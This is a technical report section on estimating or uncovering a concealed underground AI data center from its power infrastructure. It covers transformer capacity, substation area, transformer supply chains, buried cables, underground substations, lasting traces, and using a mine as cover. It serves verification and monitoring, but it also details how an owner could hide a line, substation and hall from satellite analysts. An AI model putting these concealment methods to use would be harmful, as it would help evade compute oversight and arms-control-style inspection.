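The three transformers have an installed capacity of 228 MW, about a third of the line's 652 MW. Their firm capacity is 152 MW, which is 27% above the hall's actual draw. The line's firm capacity is 326 MW, which is 172% above the draw.

The difference arises mainly because an owner can buy transformers in smaller steps. Even the lightest practical 220 kV line has capacity to spare. A bigger transformer, however, needs more copper and steel, and its core wastes power even when the load is light. An owner who expects growth can leave an empty bay and add a fourth unit later.

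The number of transformers also suggests a minimum planned load. Two 80 MVA transformers would have a firm capacity of 76 MW, so an owner planning for a smaller load would not need a third. Three therefore suggest a planned load between 76 and 152 MW, if the owner wanted exactly one spare. This rule fails when an owner duplicates all the equipment or a builder installs the transformers years before filling the hall with computers.

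Voltage constraints may limit a long line, such as a 220 kV line of several hundred kilometers, to less power than the transformers at its end could handle. The analyst should calculate both limits and use the lower one.

### Substation area as a measure

The fenced area of a substation is a poor measure of its load, although measuring it takes far less skill than identifying the transformers and can be done with lower-resolution images. Most of the ground is there to keep live conductors apart, and that spacing depends on the voltage and the number of circuits, and hardly at all on the power flowing through them.

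The table shows how much the relationship can vary. Its figures are based on an assumed bay width of 15 m and an assumed site depth of 100 m, of which the open-air switchgear takes up 60 m.

| Design | Area | Installed capacity | MW per hectare |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example, with six bays | 0.9 ha | 228 MW | 253 |
| Two spare bays added | 1.2 ha | 228 MW | 190 |
| Four bays added for lines passing through | 1.5 ha | 228 MW | 152 |
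| Gas-insulated switchgear in a small building | 0.4 ha | 228 MW | 570 |
| Three 160 MVA transformers instead of 80 MVA | 0.9 ha | 456 MW | 507 |

The ratio of power to area varies almost fourfold across ordinary substation designs. Lines passing through cause one of the largest errors in estimating capacity from area. A utility may use a substation as a junction between regions, and the yard then grows with every new line even if the local load stays the same. Gas-insulated equipment makes the yard smaller for the same load. Replacing the transformers with ones of twice the rating can double the capacity without moving the fence, since each would need only about 40% more ground.

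Steep terrain also complicates matters, because an owner may split the yard between terraces or fit it into an unusual shape. Ownership boundaries can also be unclear. All Virginia News' *Loudoun Supervisor Discusses Data Center Substation Configurations* (2026) reports on layouts with two substations per data center, so close together that they can look like one.

Area works better for comparing two substations of similar design. If one utility built both for the same customer at about the same time, they probably have similar equipment and spacing, so the known capacity of one gives a reasonable estimate for the other.

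### Power equipment at Colossus and Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists made this kind of comparison at Colossus, the AI company xAI's data center in Memphis, Tennessee. In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), published a satellite image marking an 8 MW substation northeast of the main building and a future 150 MW substation to the northwest. An image from October 2025 shows a third substation to the southeast that covers about as much ground as the northwestern one, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW.

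MLGW's figures support the inference. In May 2025 the utility announced that xAI was receiving 150 MW, with 8 MW from the older substation and 142 MW from the new one. It was building another substation to provide 150 MW more that fall. The Federation of American Scientists calls its estimate broadly accurate but warns that it may not be possible to get exact figures from images alone.

This is an easy test. It involves one pair of substations that serve the same customer in the same city, and the utility had already published the capacity of the first. It is weak evidence of how well an analyst could size an isolated substation in a country that publishes nothing. The 8 MW connection also shows that a substation next to a data center may mainly serve other customers.

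Colossus got some of its power from gas turbines on site, so an analyst who added up only the substations would have missed that part of its supply. Aerial photographs showed 35 turbines there by April 2025, although the available permits covered 15. By October 2025, the number visible had fallen to 12.

The Federation's other case is a 100 MW data center that the company Khazna is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Satellite images confirmed some of Khazna's announcements and contradicted others. The company announced on October 15, 2024 that work had begun, and an image from the previous day shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was still only nearly complete in August. Khazna first promised to open by the third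 quarter of 2025 and later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

The study dates the construction of the Ajman building but not of the transformers that will feed it. The one electrical facility it identifies nearby is a white-roofed building that belongs to the utility EtihadWE and was already there in May 2024, five months before the announcement. The study adds that substations in hot, dry countries may be indoors, so an analyst there might see only a roof.

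The Federation also says that substations and cooling equipment typically arrive after builders finish the roof and walls, shortly before commissioning. If a buried hall follows the same order, its main transformers will appear when most of the excavation is over. They would then be better evidence that a site is about to start operating than that digging has begun.

### Making and moving large transformers

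Buyers have to order transformers long before the equipment appears in satellite images. The U.S. Department of Energy's 2014 report put average delivery times in 2010 at 5 to 16 months. The wait is now much longer. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) cites a survey by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that found an average of 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the largest, which connect power stations to the grid. *美国电网设备短缺加剧 变压器交货周期创历史新高* (CFi.CN, 2026) dates that survey to the second quarter of 2025.

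More recent reports describe similar or longer waits. Seattle DJC's *Short supplies of crucial equipment stymie changes to US electricity grid*, from November 2026, reports waits of more than three years for some orders. Dunlop (2026), in *Transformer shortages are straining America’s power grid*, cites analysts who put the wait for high-capacity units at up to four years. Gordon (2026), in *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, expects the American shortage to last through 2030.

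A data center takes about two years to build, so a buyer facing an average wait has to order the transformers before construction starts. An inspector with access to manufacturers' order books could therefore learn of a site before any ground was broken. But some deliveries are faster than average. The 150 MW substation at Colossus was still a plan in July 2024 and was supplying power by May 2025. Its transformers were almost certainly ordered much earlier or already in stock.

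Order books would also contain useful technical details, because manufacturers design most large transformers for a particular customer. The U.S. Department of Energy cites an industry estimate that manufacturers build an average of only 1.3 units per design. The Ukrainian manufacturer ZTR has published a customer list that gives the site, rating, voltage, cooling type and year of each order. It includes four 90 MVA, 220 kV transformers, slightly larger than those in the example, for geothermal power stations in Kenya. It also notes that they would stand at an altitude of 2,000 m in air containing hydrogen sulfide. An order for water-cooled transformers to fit a tunnel would reveal similar details about its site.

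Such openness is voluntary, and American utilities usually keep their bidding results confidential. Public trade statistics are less detailed, since they group all oil-filled transformers above 10 MVA under one international customs code and give totals by country without naming the final site. The United States buys about 80% of its large power transformers abroad, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, according to CFi.CN, so three 80 MVA units would be hard to notice among its imports. They might stand out in the records of a small country that imports a few each year, but a government could still declare them for an ordinary city substation and send them elsewhere.

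Moving a large transformer is harder to hide. Its core, coils and oil together often weigh several hundred tons, according to Siemens Energy. Crews drain the oil and remove the radiators and bushings before transport, but the remaining load may need a road trailer with 12 axles and 192 wheels that fills two lanes. In the United States, the load also needs permits from every state on the route, and sometimes bridge inspections and temporary road closures. The heaviest units sent by rail travel on Schnabel cars, which hold the load between two sets of wheels. North America had only about 30 of these cars in 2014.

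The transformers in the example are less conspicuous. TDI Group's 90 MVA furnace unit weighs 88 tonnes without its oil, just under the Department of Energy's figure of about 91 tonnes for the heaviest normal load on an American railroad. A 220 kV unit may weigh somewhat more. It would still be an exceptional load on a mountain road, and the builder might have to widen bends or strengthen bridges. Those changes would remain visible afterward, but tunneling machinery can require them too.

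Checks on orders and imports fail when a country makes its own transformers. China is the clearest case. Caixin's *China's Power-Equipment Makers Ride AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) reports that China has 60% of the world's manufacturing capacity and that its companies deliver faster than foreign competitors. China also makes the special steel for transformer cores. Its four producers accounted for 35% of world output in 2009 and sold most of it at home. China could therefore supply a secret site without the steel or the transformer crossing a border, and only Chinese companies and officials would hold the records. Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and several European countries also have factories that could supply a 120 MW hall.

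A country without a factory has other ways around the check. Its grid company could release spare transformers or take some from a substation it was closing. The country could also buy used ones, as the listings from TDI Group and HGP Auction suggest. Old units may not match the voltages the hall needs, but a builder who can design everything beyond the transformers has some freedom to adapt.

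## Burying or enclosing the line and the substation

An owner who wants to hide the 220 kV line and the three transformers can put them underground or under a roof. Both methods are common. Cities bury lines because they lack space, and many hydropower stations have large transformers inside mountains. A buried connection costs several times as much as an overhead one, but over 20 km it would still cost much less than the computing hall. It would also remove most of what an analyst could measure. But the construction would be visible for months, and a few traces would remain for as long as the cable does.

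### Insulation, heat and joints

Air insulates and cools an overhead conductor. A buried conductor needs its own insulation, which is now almost always cross-linked polyethylene (XLPE), a plastic that can operate at up to 90°C. Manufacturers form the plastic around a copper or aluminum core, then add a watertight metal barrier and a tough outer sheath. On land, a three-phase circuit normally uses three separate cables.

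Heat escapes slowly through soil, and more slowly from deeper cables. DESNZ's *Study of the Potential for Cost Reduction in Undergrounding Transmission Lines* (2025), which the engineering firm Ramboll wrote for the British energy ministry, calculates that each watt of heat from a meter of cable warms the cable by about 0.7°C at a depth of 1.5 m. At 10 m, the cable warms by 1.1°C in a water-filled pipe and 2.3°C in an air-filled one. The heat a cable produces rises with the square of its current. If only the surroundings limited heat loss, the deeper cable could carry about 20% less current than the shallow one if its pipe held water, and 44% less if it held air.

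To keep buried cables from overheating, designers use thicker conductors, space the cables farther apart and backfill the trenches with cement-bound sand, which conducts heat better than most soil. Even so, matching a 400 kV overhead line with two circuits may take 12 cables in four trenches, according to National Grid's *Undergrounding high voltage electricity transmission lines*.

The hall in the example needs much less. A cable rated at 1,000 A gives a 220 kV circuit a capacity of 381 MVA, slightly more than the 343 MVA of one overhead circuit, so six cables can replace the whole line. If a deep section reduced the rating by 44%, one circuit could still carry 213 MVA. The hall draws only 126 MVA, so its owner can bury the cables in places where a more heavily loaded link would overheat.

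Joining the cable is much of the work. A large cable can weigh 50 kg per meter, so trucks usually deliver it in lengths of 500–1,000 m, and crews join the pieces in concrete-lined pits called joint bays. DESNZ assumes a joint bay every 800 m. A 20 km route would then have 24 joint positions, and six cables would need 144 joints. Each joint requires clean, dry conditions and specialist workers. *A Comparison of Electricity Transmission Technologies* (2025), a study by the engineering consultancy Mott MacDonald for Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology, allows three to four weeks for a bay with three joints. If each three-cable circuit has its own bays, the route needs 48 bays, which would take six teams working at once 24 to 32 weeks.

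Manufacturers can now make cables up to 2 km long, which would reduce the number of joint positions from 24 to 9. But the drums would be far heavier, perhaps too heavy for a mountain road.

### Charging current

A cable's core and metal screen lie close together with insulation between them, so the cable acts as a long capacitor. Alternating voltage charges and discharges it in every cycle. The current that does this, called the charging current, flows even when the cable delivers no power. For each kilometer it equals

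2π × frequency × capacitance × voltage / √3.

A typical 220 kV cable has a capacitance of about 0.2 microfarads (µF) per km. At 50 Hz, the charging current is

2π × 50 × 0.0000002 × 220,000 / √3 ≈ 8 A per km,

or 160 A over 20 km. The corresponding reactive power is √3 × 220 × 0.16 ≈ 61 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), about 3 MVAr per km. The same capacitance gives 4.8 MVAr per km at 275 kV and 10 at 400 kV, which agrees with the figures DESNZ uses for circuits with one cable per phase.

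The charging current peaks a quarter of a cycle away from the useful current, so the two combine like the short sides of a right triangle. A cable rated at 1,000 A can therefore still carry √(1,000² − 160²) = 987 A of useful current, a loss of only 1.3%. The hall's equipment would absorb 39 of the 61 MVAr that the cable produces. With both circuits switched on, the cables produce 122 MVAr, which leaves a surplus of 83 MVAr. The grid would have to absorb this surplus, or the owner would have to install a shunt reactor.

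On longer routes the loss grows quickly. The third column of the table applies if the grid supplies all the charging current from one end. The fourth applies if a reactor at the far end supplies half of it, which halves the charging current at either end.

| Length | Charging current | Useful current, no reactor | Useful current, reactor at far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 160 A | 987 A | 997 A |
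| 50 km | 399 A | 917 A | 980 A |
| 100 km | 798 A | 603 A | 917 A |
| 125 km | 998 A | 69 A | 867 A |
| 200 km | 1,596 A | None | 603 A |

Without a reactor, charging current would use the cable's entire rating at about 125 km. Because the hall needs only 315 A of useful current, one circuit could in principle supply it at distances up to 119 km. Surplus reactive power raises the voltage along the cable, however, and this would cause trouble at a shorter distance. DESNZ cites a British planning limit of 225 MVAr per circuit, which the 220 kV cable would reach at 74 km. Beyond that, an owner would need reactors, perhaps including some at a station partway along the route, which would also have to be hidden.

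Direct current avoids the problem, because the cable charges only once, when the operator switches it on. A direct-current circuit also needs only two cables, which can lie close together in a narrow trench. But the grid supplies alternating current, so the owner needs a converter station at each end. DESNZ's figures imply that the pair costs about £700,000 per megawatt, regardless of distance. For a 120 MW hall, that is £84 million, and probably more, since the figure is based on 2,000 MW stations. The study found that British offshore wind farms usually use alternating current for offshore distances up to about 120 km and direct current beyond that. For a hall 20 km from the grid, conventional alternating-current cable is the obvious choice.

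### Cost and construction

Mott MacDonald compares average costs over the lifetime of British transmission links, including construction, maintenance and energy losses.

| Type of link | Lifetime cost per MW per km | Relative to overhead |
|---|---|---|
| Overhead line | £1,190 | 1 |
| Buried cable | £5,330 | 4.5 |
| Cable in a new tunnel | £14,100 | 11.8 |

The cost gap is wider for construction alone, because total costs also include the energy that both types of link lose. The Engineer's *IET report weighs up grid transmission costs* gives the study's example of a 15 km link for 5,000 MW, which would cost nearly £40 million to build overhead and about £330 million underground, more than eight times as much.

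These ratios matter to a utility choosing how to build a line, but for someone building a secret data center, the cost of the whole project is a more relevant comparison. DESNZ's smallest alternating-current case is a 275 kV link with two circuits and a capacity of 1,563 MW. In an ordinary trench it costs £10.4 million per km, so 20 km would cost £208 million (about $270 million at $1.30 to the pound). Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers typically cost $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which puts a 120 MW hall at $3.6 billion before excavation. Burying a link with more than ten times the capacity the hall needs would add less than 8% to that figure, so cost is a weak reason to expect a visible line.

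Terrain is a stronger obstacle to burying the line. Mott MacDonald says underground cable is poorly suited to mountains, where thin soil can slide off sloping rock and stretch or crush the cable. Crews may have to cut terraces into a hillside or blast a trench, and trucks carrying cable drums can weigh 59 tonnes. For one V-shaped valley in Scotland, engineers concluded that a tunnel was the only feasible way to put the line underground. An overhead line can span ravines and cliffs, and helicopters can deliver its towers in pieces. A site with enough solid rock for a computing hall is likely to have some of these problems, at least along the last few kilometers of the line.

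On farmland, burial can be fast. In one pass, a cable plough cuts a slot, lays a plastic duct in it and lets the soil fall back. Contractors told Ramboll that one machine covers about 1.5 km a day. If each pass lays the three ducts for one circuit, a single plough could lay the ducts for both circuits of the example in 27 working days, and crews would pull the cables through later. DESNZ estimates that total construction cost with ploughing is 60–80% of the cost with an ordinary trench, partly because DESNZ assumes that over 95% of the route, apart from crossings, is suitable for ploughing. Where crews must excavate rock first, the cost of ploughing rises by 200–300%. Mott MacDonald is more skeptical about ploughing in 400 kV cables but accepts the method as established practice up to 220 kV, the voltage in the example.

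The onshore connection for Seagreen, a Scottish offshore wind farm, is close to the example. It runs 19 km from the coast to a substation at Tealing, with three 220 kV circuits and nine cables. A plough averaged 1.45 km a day for each slot, and crews drilled beneath a railway, several roads and protected habitats. The route crosses lowland farms, so it shows that a hidden connection of this length and voltage is practical on such land, but it is little help in judging the final climb to a mountain portal.

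### Tunnels and gas-insulated lines

A tunnel avoids a continuous trench but is expensive. National Grid describes tunnels that are typically 25–30 m deep and about 4 m in diameter, with room for up to 12 cables. Fans force air through to remove heat. The main construction site covers about 3,000 m² and has a shaft 12 m wide, and each end needs a permanent building about 16 m square and 7 m high. Long tunnels also need emergency exits along the route.

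Tunnelling for a power line takes years. National Grid finished 32 km of tunnels and two substations in north London in 2018. According to Utility Week Innovate, it expects a southern set of tunnels, 3 m in diameter, to be fully operational in 2027. Boring a tunnel 4 m wide and 20 km long also removes about 250,000 m³ of solid rock, which takes up more space once broken. The owner has to put this rock somewhere, although it may be hard to distinguish from rock dug out for the computing hall.

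Someone already digging a cavern has some advantages over a city utility in building a cable tunnel. The machines, crews and rock dump are already on site, and one end of the tunnel can open inside the facility, hiding the entrance and fans at that end. Digging a short tunnel through the steepest ground and a trench across the valley would cost much less than tunneling all 20 km.

Gas-insulated lines are an alternative to cables in a tunnel. Each conductor is a metal tube, held by insulators in the center of a wider sealed tube. Pressurized gas, usually nitrogen mixed with sulfur hexafluoride (SF₆), fills the space between them. These lines can carry more current than ordinary cables, and the wide gas gap gives them a much lower capacitance, so they suit very large loads. But SF₆ is a powerful greenhouse gas, and the rigid tubes require gentle bends and a wider trench or tunnel. National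 Grid had installed only a few by 2015, and Mott MacDonald left them out of its cost comparison because it considered them unlikely to be useful outside substations. A 120 MW hall doesn't need their capacity along a 20 km route. They make more sense for the last few hundred meters, linking a cable terminal near the portal to switchgear inside.

### Large substations underground

A substation much larger than the one in the example can operate underground. Tokyo's Shin-Toyosu substation, described on TEPCO's page *Substation*, is underground and operates at 500 kV, more than twice the voltage in the example. It opened in 2000 and receives power through about 40 km of 500 kV cable. TEPCO, the city's utility, has installed underground substations at some 200 locations, including under office buildings, schools and temples, according to another of its pages, *Substations*. In 2016, more than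 90% of the transmission lines in Tokyo's 23 central wards were also underground.

Shanghai built a similar station for its 2010 World Expo. It occupies a concrete cylinder 130 m across and 34 m deep beneath a park, and opened with two transformers of 1,500 MVA each. Each one alone could supply eleven halls like the one in the example.

Fire is the main danger in a confined space, because an ordinary transformer holds tens of tonnes of oil. Many Japanese stations avoid the oil by using SF₆ as both insulation and coolant. T&D World's *Increasing Capacity to Central Tokyo* describes gas-insulated transformers that operate at more than five times atmospheric pressure, and identifies disaster prevention as the most important consideration in designing an urban underground substation. Ceiling height is the next consideration, because a lower ceiling allows a shallower station, which is much less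 expensive to excavate.

These transformers come in large sizes. *Realization of the Compact Outdoor Substation by Advanced Gas-insulated Transformers* describes 275 kV units of 300 MVA in underground substations, more than twice the hall's load. Because the gas does not burn, fire safety places fewer limits on the layout. Manufacturers split each unit into three single-phase transformers so that it can be transported. They also divide the voltage-adjusting switch into two tanks to reduce the height of the room.

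Hydropower stations are a closer match for a mountain site. Many have a transformer hall parallel to the turbine hall, with a separate chamber for each oil-filled transformer. Fire walls, water sprays and drainage pits help contain a transformer fire. Water also carries away the transformers' heat. Workers bring the transformers in on trailers or rails through the main access tunnel.

Dinorwig, a pumped-storage station in north Wales, has an underground substation and a buried line. It can generate about 1,700 MW, and its transformer hall is roughly 160 m long and more than 20 m wide. Its 400 kV cables run underground for about 10 km to the grid substation at Pentir because the planners wanted no towers in the landscape. The same arrangement could supply a very large data center if the power flowed the other way. A buried connection is not in itself suspicious, since owners also bury lines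 to protect scenery or keep them safe from storms.

The example needs a much smaller chamber. Three 80 MVA transformers and gas-insulated switchgear could fit in a space about 60 m long, 15 m wide and 12 m high. That is 10,800 m³, the same volume as 300 m of tunnel with a cross-section of 6 m by 6 m. The transformers would also fit through a tunnel of that size once crews had removed their radiators and bushings. If the tunnel were too narrow, the owner could order single-phase units, each with a third of the rating. By the scaling rule for transformers, each would weigh about 44% as much, or roughly 39 tonnes instead of 88.

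Cooling the transformers would be the easy part of enclosing the substation. The three units would together give off about 0.4 MW of heat at the hall's normal load, an estimate scaled down from the losses of the auctioned 220 MVA transformer. The hall itself gives off nearly 120 MW, so a water system that can cool the servers can also cool the transformers with hardly any extra flow.

Putting the substation inside the mountain is therefore the cheapest concealment for someone who is already excavating a hall. It also hides the transformers, whose 228 MW is the best upper limit on the hall's size, so the analyst has to use the overhead line's 652 MW instead.

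### Substations in ordinary buildings

Putting a substation under a roof hides almost as much as putting it in a cavern. But an analyst cannot assume that an enclosed substation, such as the rectangular buildings Epoch AI describes in China, is an attempt to hide something. Utilities enclose substations to save land, reduce noise and protect equipment from dust, salt or extreme heat.

When a substation is inside a building, overhead images don't show the number of transformers or the size of their tanks. The building's area is no better a guide to capacity than the fenced area of an open-air yard. Oil-filled transformers often stand in bays along one wall, with large doors for replacing them and louvers or roof fans for cooling. Their radiators may be outside even when the tanks are inside. Counting the doors can give the number of transformers, though the owner may have built an empty bay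 for expansion.

The connection to the grid is harder to disguise. An overhead line has to stop at the building, usually at a dead-end tower or at terminals on the roof or wall, and the analyst can still estimate its voltage and number of circuits there. If both the line and the substation are hidden, the building could pass for a warehouse, and the analyst could learn its purpose only from its construction history or a visit.

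### Traces that fade

The trench is most visible while it is open. National Grid's *Installation of High Voltage Underground Cables* gives a typical working width of 40–80 m for a large 400 kV link, because the area includes a temporary road and space for the excavated soil. The two trenches in the example might need a strip about 25 m wide. That is two or three pixels across in free Sentinel-2 images, enough to show bare soil running across green fields. Commercial images would show the trenches, cable drums and vehicles.

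Crews then erase most of this evidence. National Grid's *Soils and drainage* explains that they fill the trenches, remove the road, level and loosen the ground, and try to return the topsoil at its original depth. On farmland the strip may be hard to find after a few harvests. A faint line can reappear in a dry summer, when crops above the disturbed soil grow differently. Laying the cable with a plough leaves even less to see because the trench is open only briefly.

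Joint bays may be a better clue than the trench. SSEN Transmission expects the bays for a 400 kV line with two circuits to occupy a width of about 45 m. DESNZ describes much smaller individual bays, about 7 m by 3 m and 2 m deep. Work at each bay continues for weeks, even if the cable was laid by plough. The example would have 24 such sites, about 800 m apart, in a line leading toward the portal. This pattern helps distinguish a power cable from a gas or water pipe, which leaves a similar scar but does not need a large concrete chamber every few hundred meters.

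After the work, soil or paving covers the bays, but at some of them workers still need access to the equipment that grounds the cables' metal screens. Owners can put this equipment in cabinets above ground, which may have farmers' fences or bollards around them for protection. An owner concerned about secrecy would instead put it in boxes below ground, with only a cover showing.

A road may be the best way to hide a cable trench. The portal needs an access road anyway, and utilities have long laid cables under roads. Laying the cable during road construction leaves a single strip of disturbed ground, which the road seems to explain. The analyst would then have to look for joint bays during construction or rows of covers afterward.

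### Traces that stay

In forest, the route of a buried cable remains visible because it must be kept clear of trees, whose roots can damage the cable and dry out the soil around it. National Grid forbids trees within 3 m of a trench. Two trenches 1.5 m wide and 5 m apart therefore need a treeless strip about 14 m wide. This strip is narrower than the one under most high-voltage lines but still detectable, though it could look like a forest track or firebreak. Running the cable through a tunnel or under an existing road avoids the need to clear a strip.

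If the owner buries only the last stretch, the change from overhead line to cable is easy to see. The overhead line ends at a heavy tower in a fenced yard called a sealing end compound, where tall insulators connect the conductors to the cables. The yard measures about 30 m by 80 m at 400 kV and can be smaller at 220 kV. A high-voltage line that ends in such a yard, with no substation beside it, must continue underground. The analyst can estimate capacity from the overhead part and start searching for the load nearby. To avoid leaving this clue, the owner has to bury the line all the way back to the grid substation.

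A cable tunnel has ventilation buildings and emergency exits, though those at the mountain end can be inside the facility. An underground substation in a city may need separate air vents or cooling equipment on a nearby roof. A substation inside a mountain can share the computing hall's ventilation and cooling water, so it may have no visible outlet of its own.

Warm soil is a weak sign of a buried line. A fully loaded cable can warm the ground enough to melt snow early or affect plants, but the hall draws only about 165 A through each of the six cables when both circuits share the load. At that current, the conductors give off less than 3% of the heat they would at 1,000 A, though charging current and losses in the insulation add a little more. Free satellite thermal images have pixels roughly 100 m wide, too coarse to detect such a narrow, faint strip. Magnetic instruments might find the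 cable, but only from close range.

The grid substation is the hardest part to hide. Two new circuits need two more bays, which widen an open-air yard by about 30 m, and perhaps a new shunt reactor. An analyst can compare the number of bays with the number of lines leaving the yard and look for circuits with no apparent destination. This method fails if the grid substation is indoors, and in a large yard the extra bays may serve declared city cables or future lines. It is also a poor guide to the hall's size, because a standard 220 kV breaker can handle far more current than the hall needs.

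### The value of older images

A buried cable may operate for 40 years or more, but the visible traces of its trench and joint bays fade, so the date of an image can matter more than its sharpness. Sentinel-2 has photographed most land every few days since its second satellite began work in 2017, and Epoch AI already uses the images to date land clearing at data centers. If jointing alone takes about six months in the example, Sentinel-2 would pass over the work dozens of times, and some of the images would probably show the strip even in a cloudy region.

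The most efficient search starts from a suspected portal or a grid substation with unexplained bays, and the analyst checks earlier images for a line of disturbed ground between the two. High-resolution images from the months when the ground was disturbed, if any company took them, could show the number of trenches and the cable drums. Three cables in a trench suggest one circuit, and six in two trenches suggest the arrangement in the example. The thickness of each conductor would be uncertain, as with an overhead line.

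Older images can also show equipment that a roof now hides. A commercial image from the construction period might show transformers waiting outside the building or foundations for three units. The transformers may be visible only briefly, since large ones often arrive late and may go straight inside. For a substation in a cavern, the only useful image might be one of a transformer on its trailer, which a satellite could capture only if it passed on the right day.

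Finding no sign of a cable in archived images is weak evidence that none exists. The owner may have laid it before frequent images became available, under a road, by plough during cloudy weather, or along an existing pipeline route where fresh soil would not stand out. A search is most reliable for a recent project whose cable crosses open farmland in a conventional trench, and least reliable for a data center close to an existing power station or large industrial site, where the cable may be only a few hundred meters long and never leave the owner's land.

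## Sharing a supply with a mine or a power station

An underground data hall does not need its own long power line if it can draw power from a large facility that is already there. That facility is the hall's host, and the electricity the host openly uses is the host load. A mine is a good host because mining explains the tunnels and excavated rock as well as the power line. A power station can supply a hall without any new line. The equipment looks normal in both cases, so the analyst has to work out whether the host's own operations account for all the power.

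### What a mine does with its electricity

Most of a metal mine's electricity goes into breaking rock. Copper ore usually contains about 1% copper or less, in very small grains. A plant called a concentrator crushes the ore, grinds it to powder in rotating mills and floats the copper minerals off in tanks of water. An underground mine also uses electricity for fans to supply fresh air, hoists or conveyors to raise the ore, and pumps to keep the tunnels dry.

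*Power Requirements of Mine, Mine Facilities, and Alternative Tailings Storage Facilities* (Garrett, 2019) projects that power demand at Resolution Copper, a planned underground mine in Arizona, would peak at 250 MW in 2038.

| Use | Peak power |
|---|---|
| Concentrator | 113 MW |
| Hoists | 58 MW |
| Underground crushers and conveyors | 27 MW |
| Ventilation | 21 MW |
| Refrigeration | 18 MW |
| Pumping water out of the mine | 6 MW |
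| Other | 7 MW |

The concentrator alone would use nearly as much as the 120 MW hall in the example.

To estimate the load of a different mine, an analyst needs a figure for electricity use per tonne of ore. Chile's state copper commission, Cochilco, surveys operations that produce 98% of the country's copper. Its *Consumo energético de la minería del cobre al año 2024* (2025) reports that underground mining used 35.6 megajoules, or 9.9 kilowatt-hours (kWh), of electricity per tonne of ore. That is about eight times as much electricity as open-pit mining, which runs mainly on diesel. Concentrators have averaged another 21.8 kWh per tonne over the past 15 years. An underground mine with its own concentrator therefore uses about 32 kWh per tonne, or perhaps 35 kWh with workshops, offices and water supply.

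Ore tonnage is a better basis for the estimate than copper tonnage. Between 2010 and 2024, Chilean concentrators' electricity use rose 5% per tonne of ore but 46% per tonne of copper, as the mines worked lower-grade and harder rock.

Oyu Tolgoi, a Mongolian mine that Rio Tinto manages, fits the Chilean figures well. According to the *Oyu Tolgoi Operations Technical Report Summary* (2022), its concentrator has two 20 MW mills for coarse grinding and four 11.4 MW mills for fine grinding, a total of 85.6 MW. At the plant's design rate of 95,000 tonnes a day, the mills use at most 21.6 kWh per tonne. A 220 kV line with two circuits, like the one in the example, supplies the mine. Each circuit can carry about 400 MW, enough for the whole mine.

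Kamoa-Kakula, an underground copper mine in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, probably uses much more electricity per tonne of ore than the Chilean average. Green Building Africa's *Ivanhoe copper mine complex in DRC imports power from Zambia and Mozambique* (2024) puts the peak demand of its first two phases at about 105 MW. Creamer Media's *New integrated plan reveals Kamoa-Kakula's true long-life nature* (2023) gives their capacity as 9.2 million tonnes of ore a year. At peak demand all year, these phases would use 100 kWh per tonne, three times the Chilean average. The third phase, at 45 MW and 5 million tonnes a year, would use 79 kWh per tonne. Average demand is lower than peak demand, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

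Older Canadian data also vary widely. Natural Resources Canada's *Benchmarking the Energy Consumption of Canadian Underground Bulk Mines* (2005) found that 11 mines used between 58 and 143 kWh per tonne before the ore reached the mill. These totals include diesel and other fuels. Ventilation used 28–55 kWh per tonne, and hoisting used 4–21 kWh per tonne. Depth explains part of the range for hoisting, since lifting a tonne one kilometer takes 2.7 kWh before losses.

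### Why a mine is good cover

A working mine would account for most of the surface signs of a buried computing hall. The plan for Oyu Tolgoi's underground mine includes two sloping access tunnels, five shafts and 211 km of tunnels. More than 300 vehicles work there around the clock. An outside observer could not tell if one side tunnel led to a computing hall.

The mine's output would also hide the rock dug out for the hall. Assuming the caverns had a volume of 250,000 m³, digging them would produce about 675,000 tonnes of rock. A mine that raises 30,000 tonnes a day moves that much in 23 days.

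A mine's truck traffic could also hide server deliveries. From ore with 1% copper, such a mine would ship about 1,000 tonnes of concentrate a day, or more than 30 truckloads, while all the servers in the hall would weigh about 1,500 tonnes in total. A mine also gives its owner a reason to bring in large transformers.

Even cooling plants and generators would look normal at a mine. Resolution's planners expect to need 18 MW for refrigeration. Kamoa-Kakula's owners planned to have more than 200 MW of backup generators on site by the end of 2024, enough to run the 120 MW hall through a power cut.

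A new mine may also have spare supply for years. By Garrett's figures, Resolution would need 82 MW in 2029, 98 MW in 2031, 132 MW in 2032 and eventually 250 MW. If a mine with this schedule had its full 250 MW supply from the start, a 120 MW hall beside it could run until the end of 2031 without pushing the total above that limit.

Using a mine as cover has drawbacks. Blasting shakes the ground and fills the air with dust, so the hall would need its own sealed tunnels some distance away. Oyu Tolgoi uses block caving, in which miners undercut the ore so that it collapses under its own weight, and the collapse eventually reaches the surface. A hall would have to be well outside the collapse zone. A large mine also employs many people who might notice the hall and talk about it. At Oyu Tolgoi, foreigners made up 25% of the mining contractor's underground workforce and 40% of the construction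 contractor's. A state could exclude foreigners, but it would still need miners, who might also talk.

A disused mine has far fewer potential witnesses, but it uses almost no power of its own. Resolution's site needed only about 11 MW in 2019, years before production, mainly for hoists, fans, cooling and pumps. If a closed mine drew 130 MW, its owner would have no good explanation.

### Subtracting the host load

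An analyst can test a mine's cover story with simple arithmetic. The hidden load is the total power minus the host load, and

host load (MW) = ore per day (tonnes) × kWh per tonne ÷ 24,000.

Cold War analysts used the same kind of subtraction to estimate the power of Soviet atomic plants. The US Geological Survey also set a civilian precedent for the method by estimating the annual electricity use of mines across sub-Saharan Africa.

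Company reports may give the amount of ore, but a government hiding a hall could falsify them, and the waste is harder to fake. Nearly all the ore leaves the concentrator as tailings, which are wet, ground-up rock that mines usually store behind dams. A mine that processes 30,000 tonnes a day produces roughly 7 million m³ of tailings a year, enough to raise the surface of a 1 km² pond by 7 m, which satellites can measure. An ore estimate based on the pond will be too low if the mine packs some of its tailings into worked-out areas underground.

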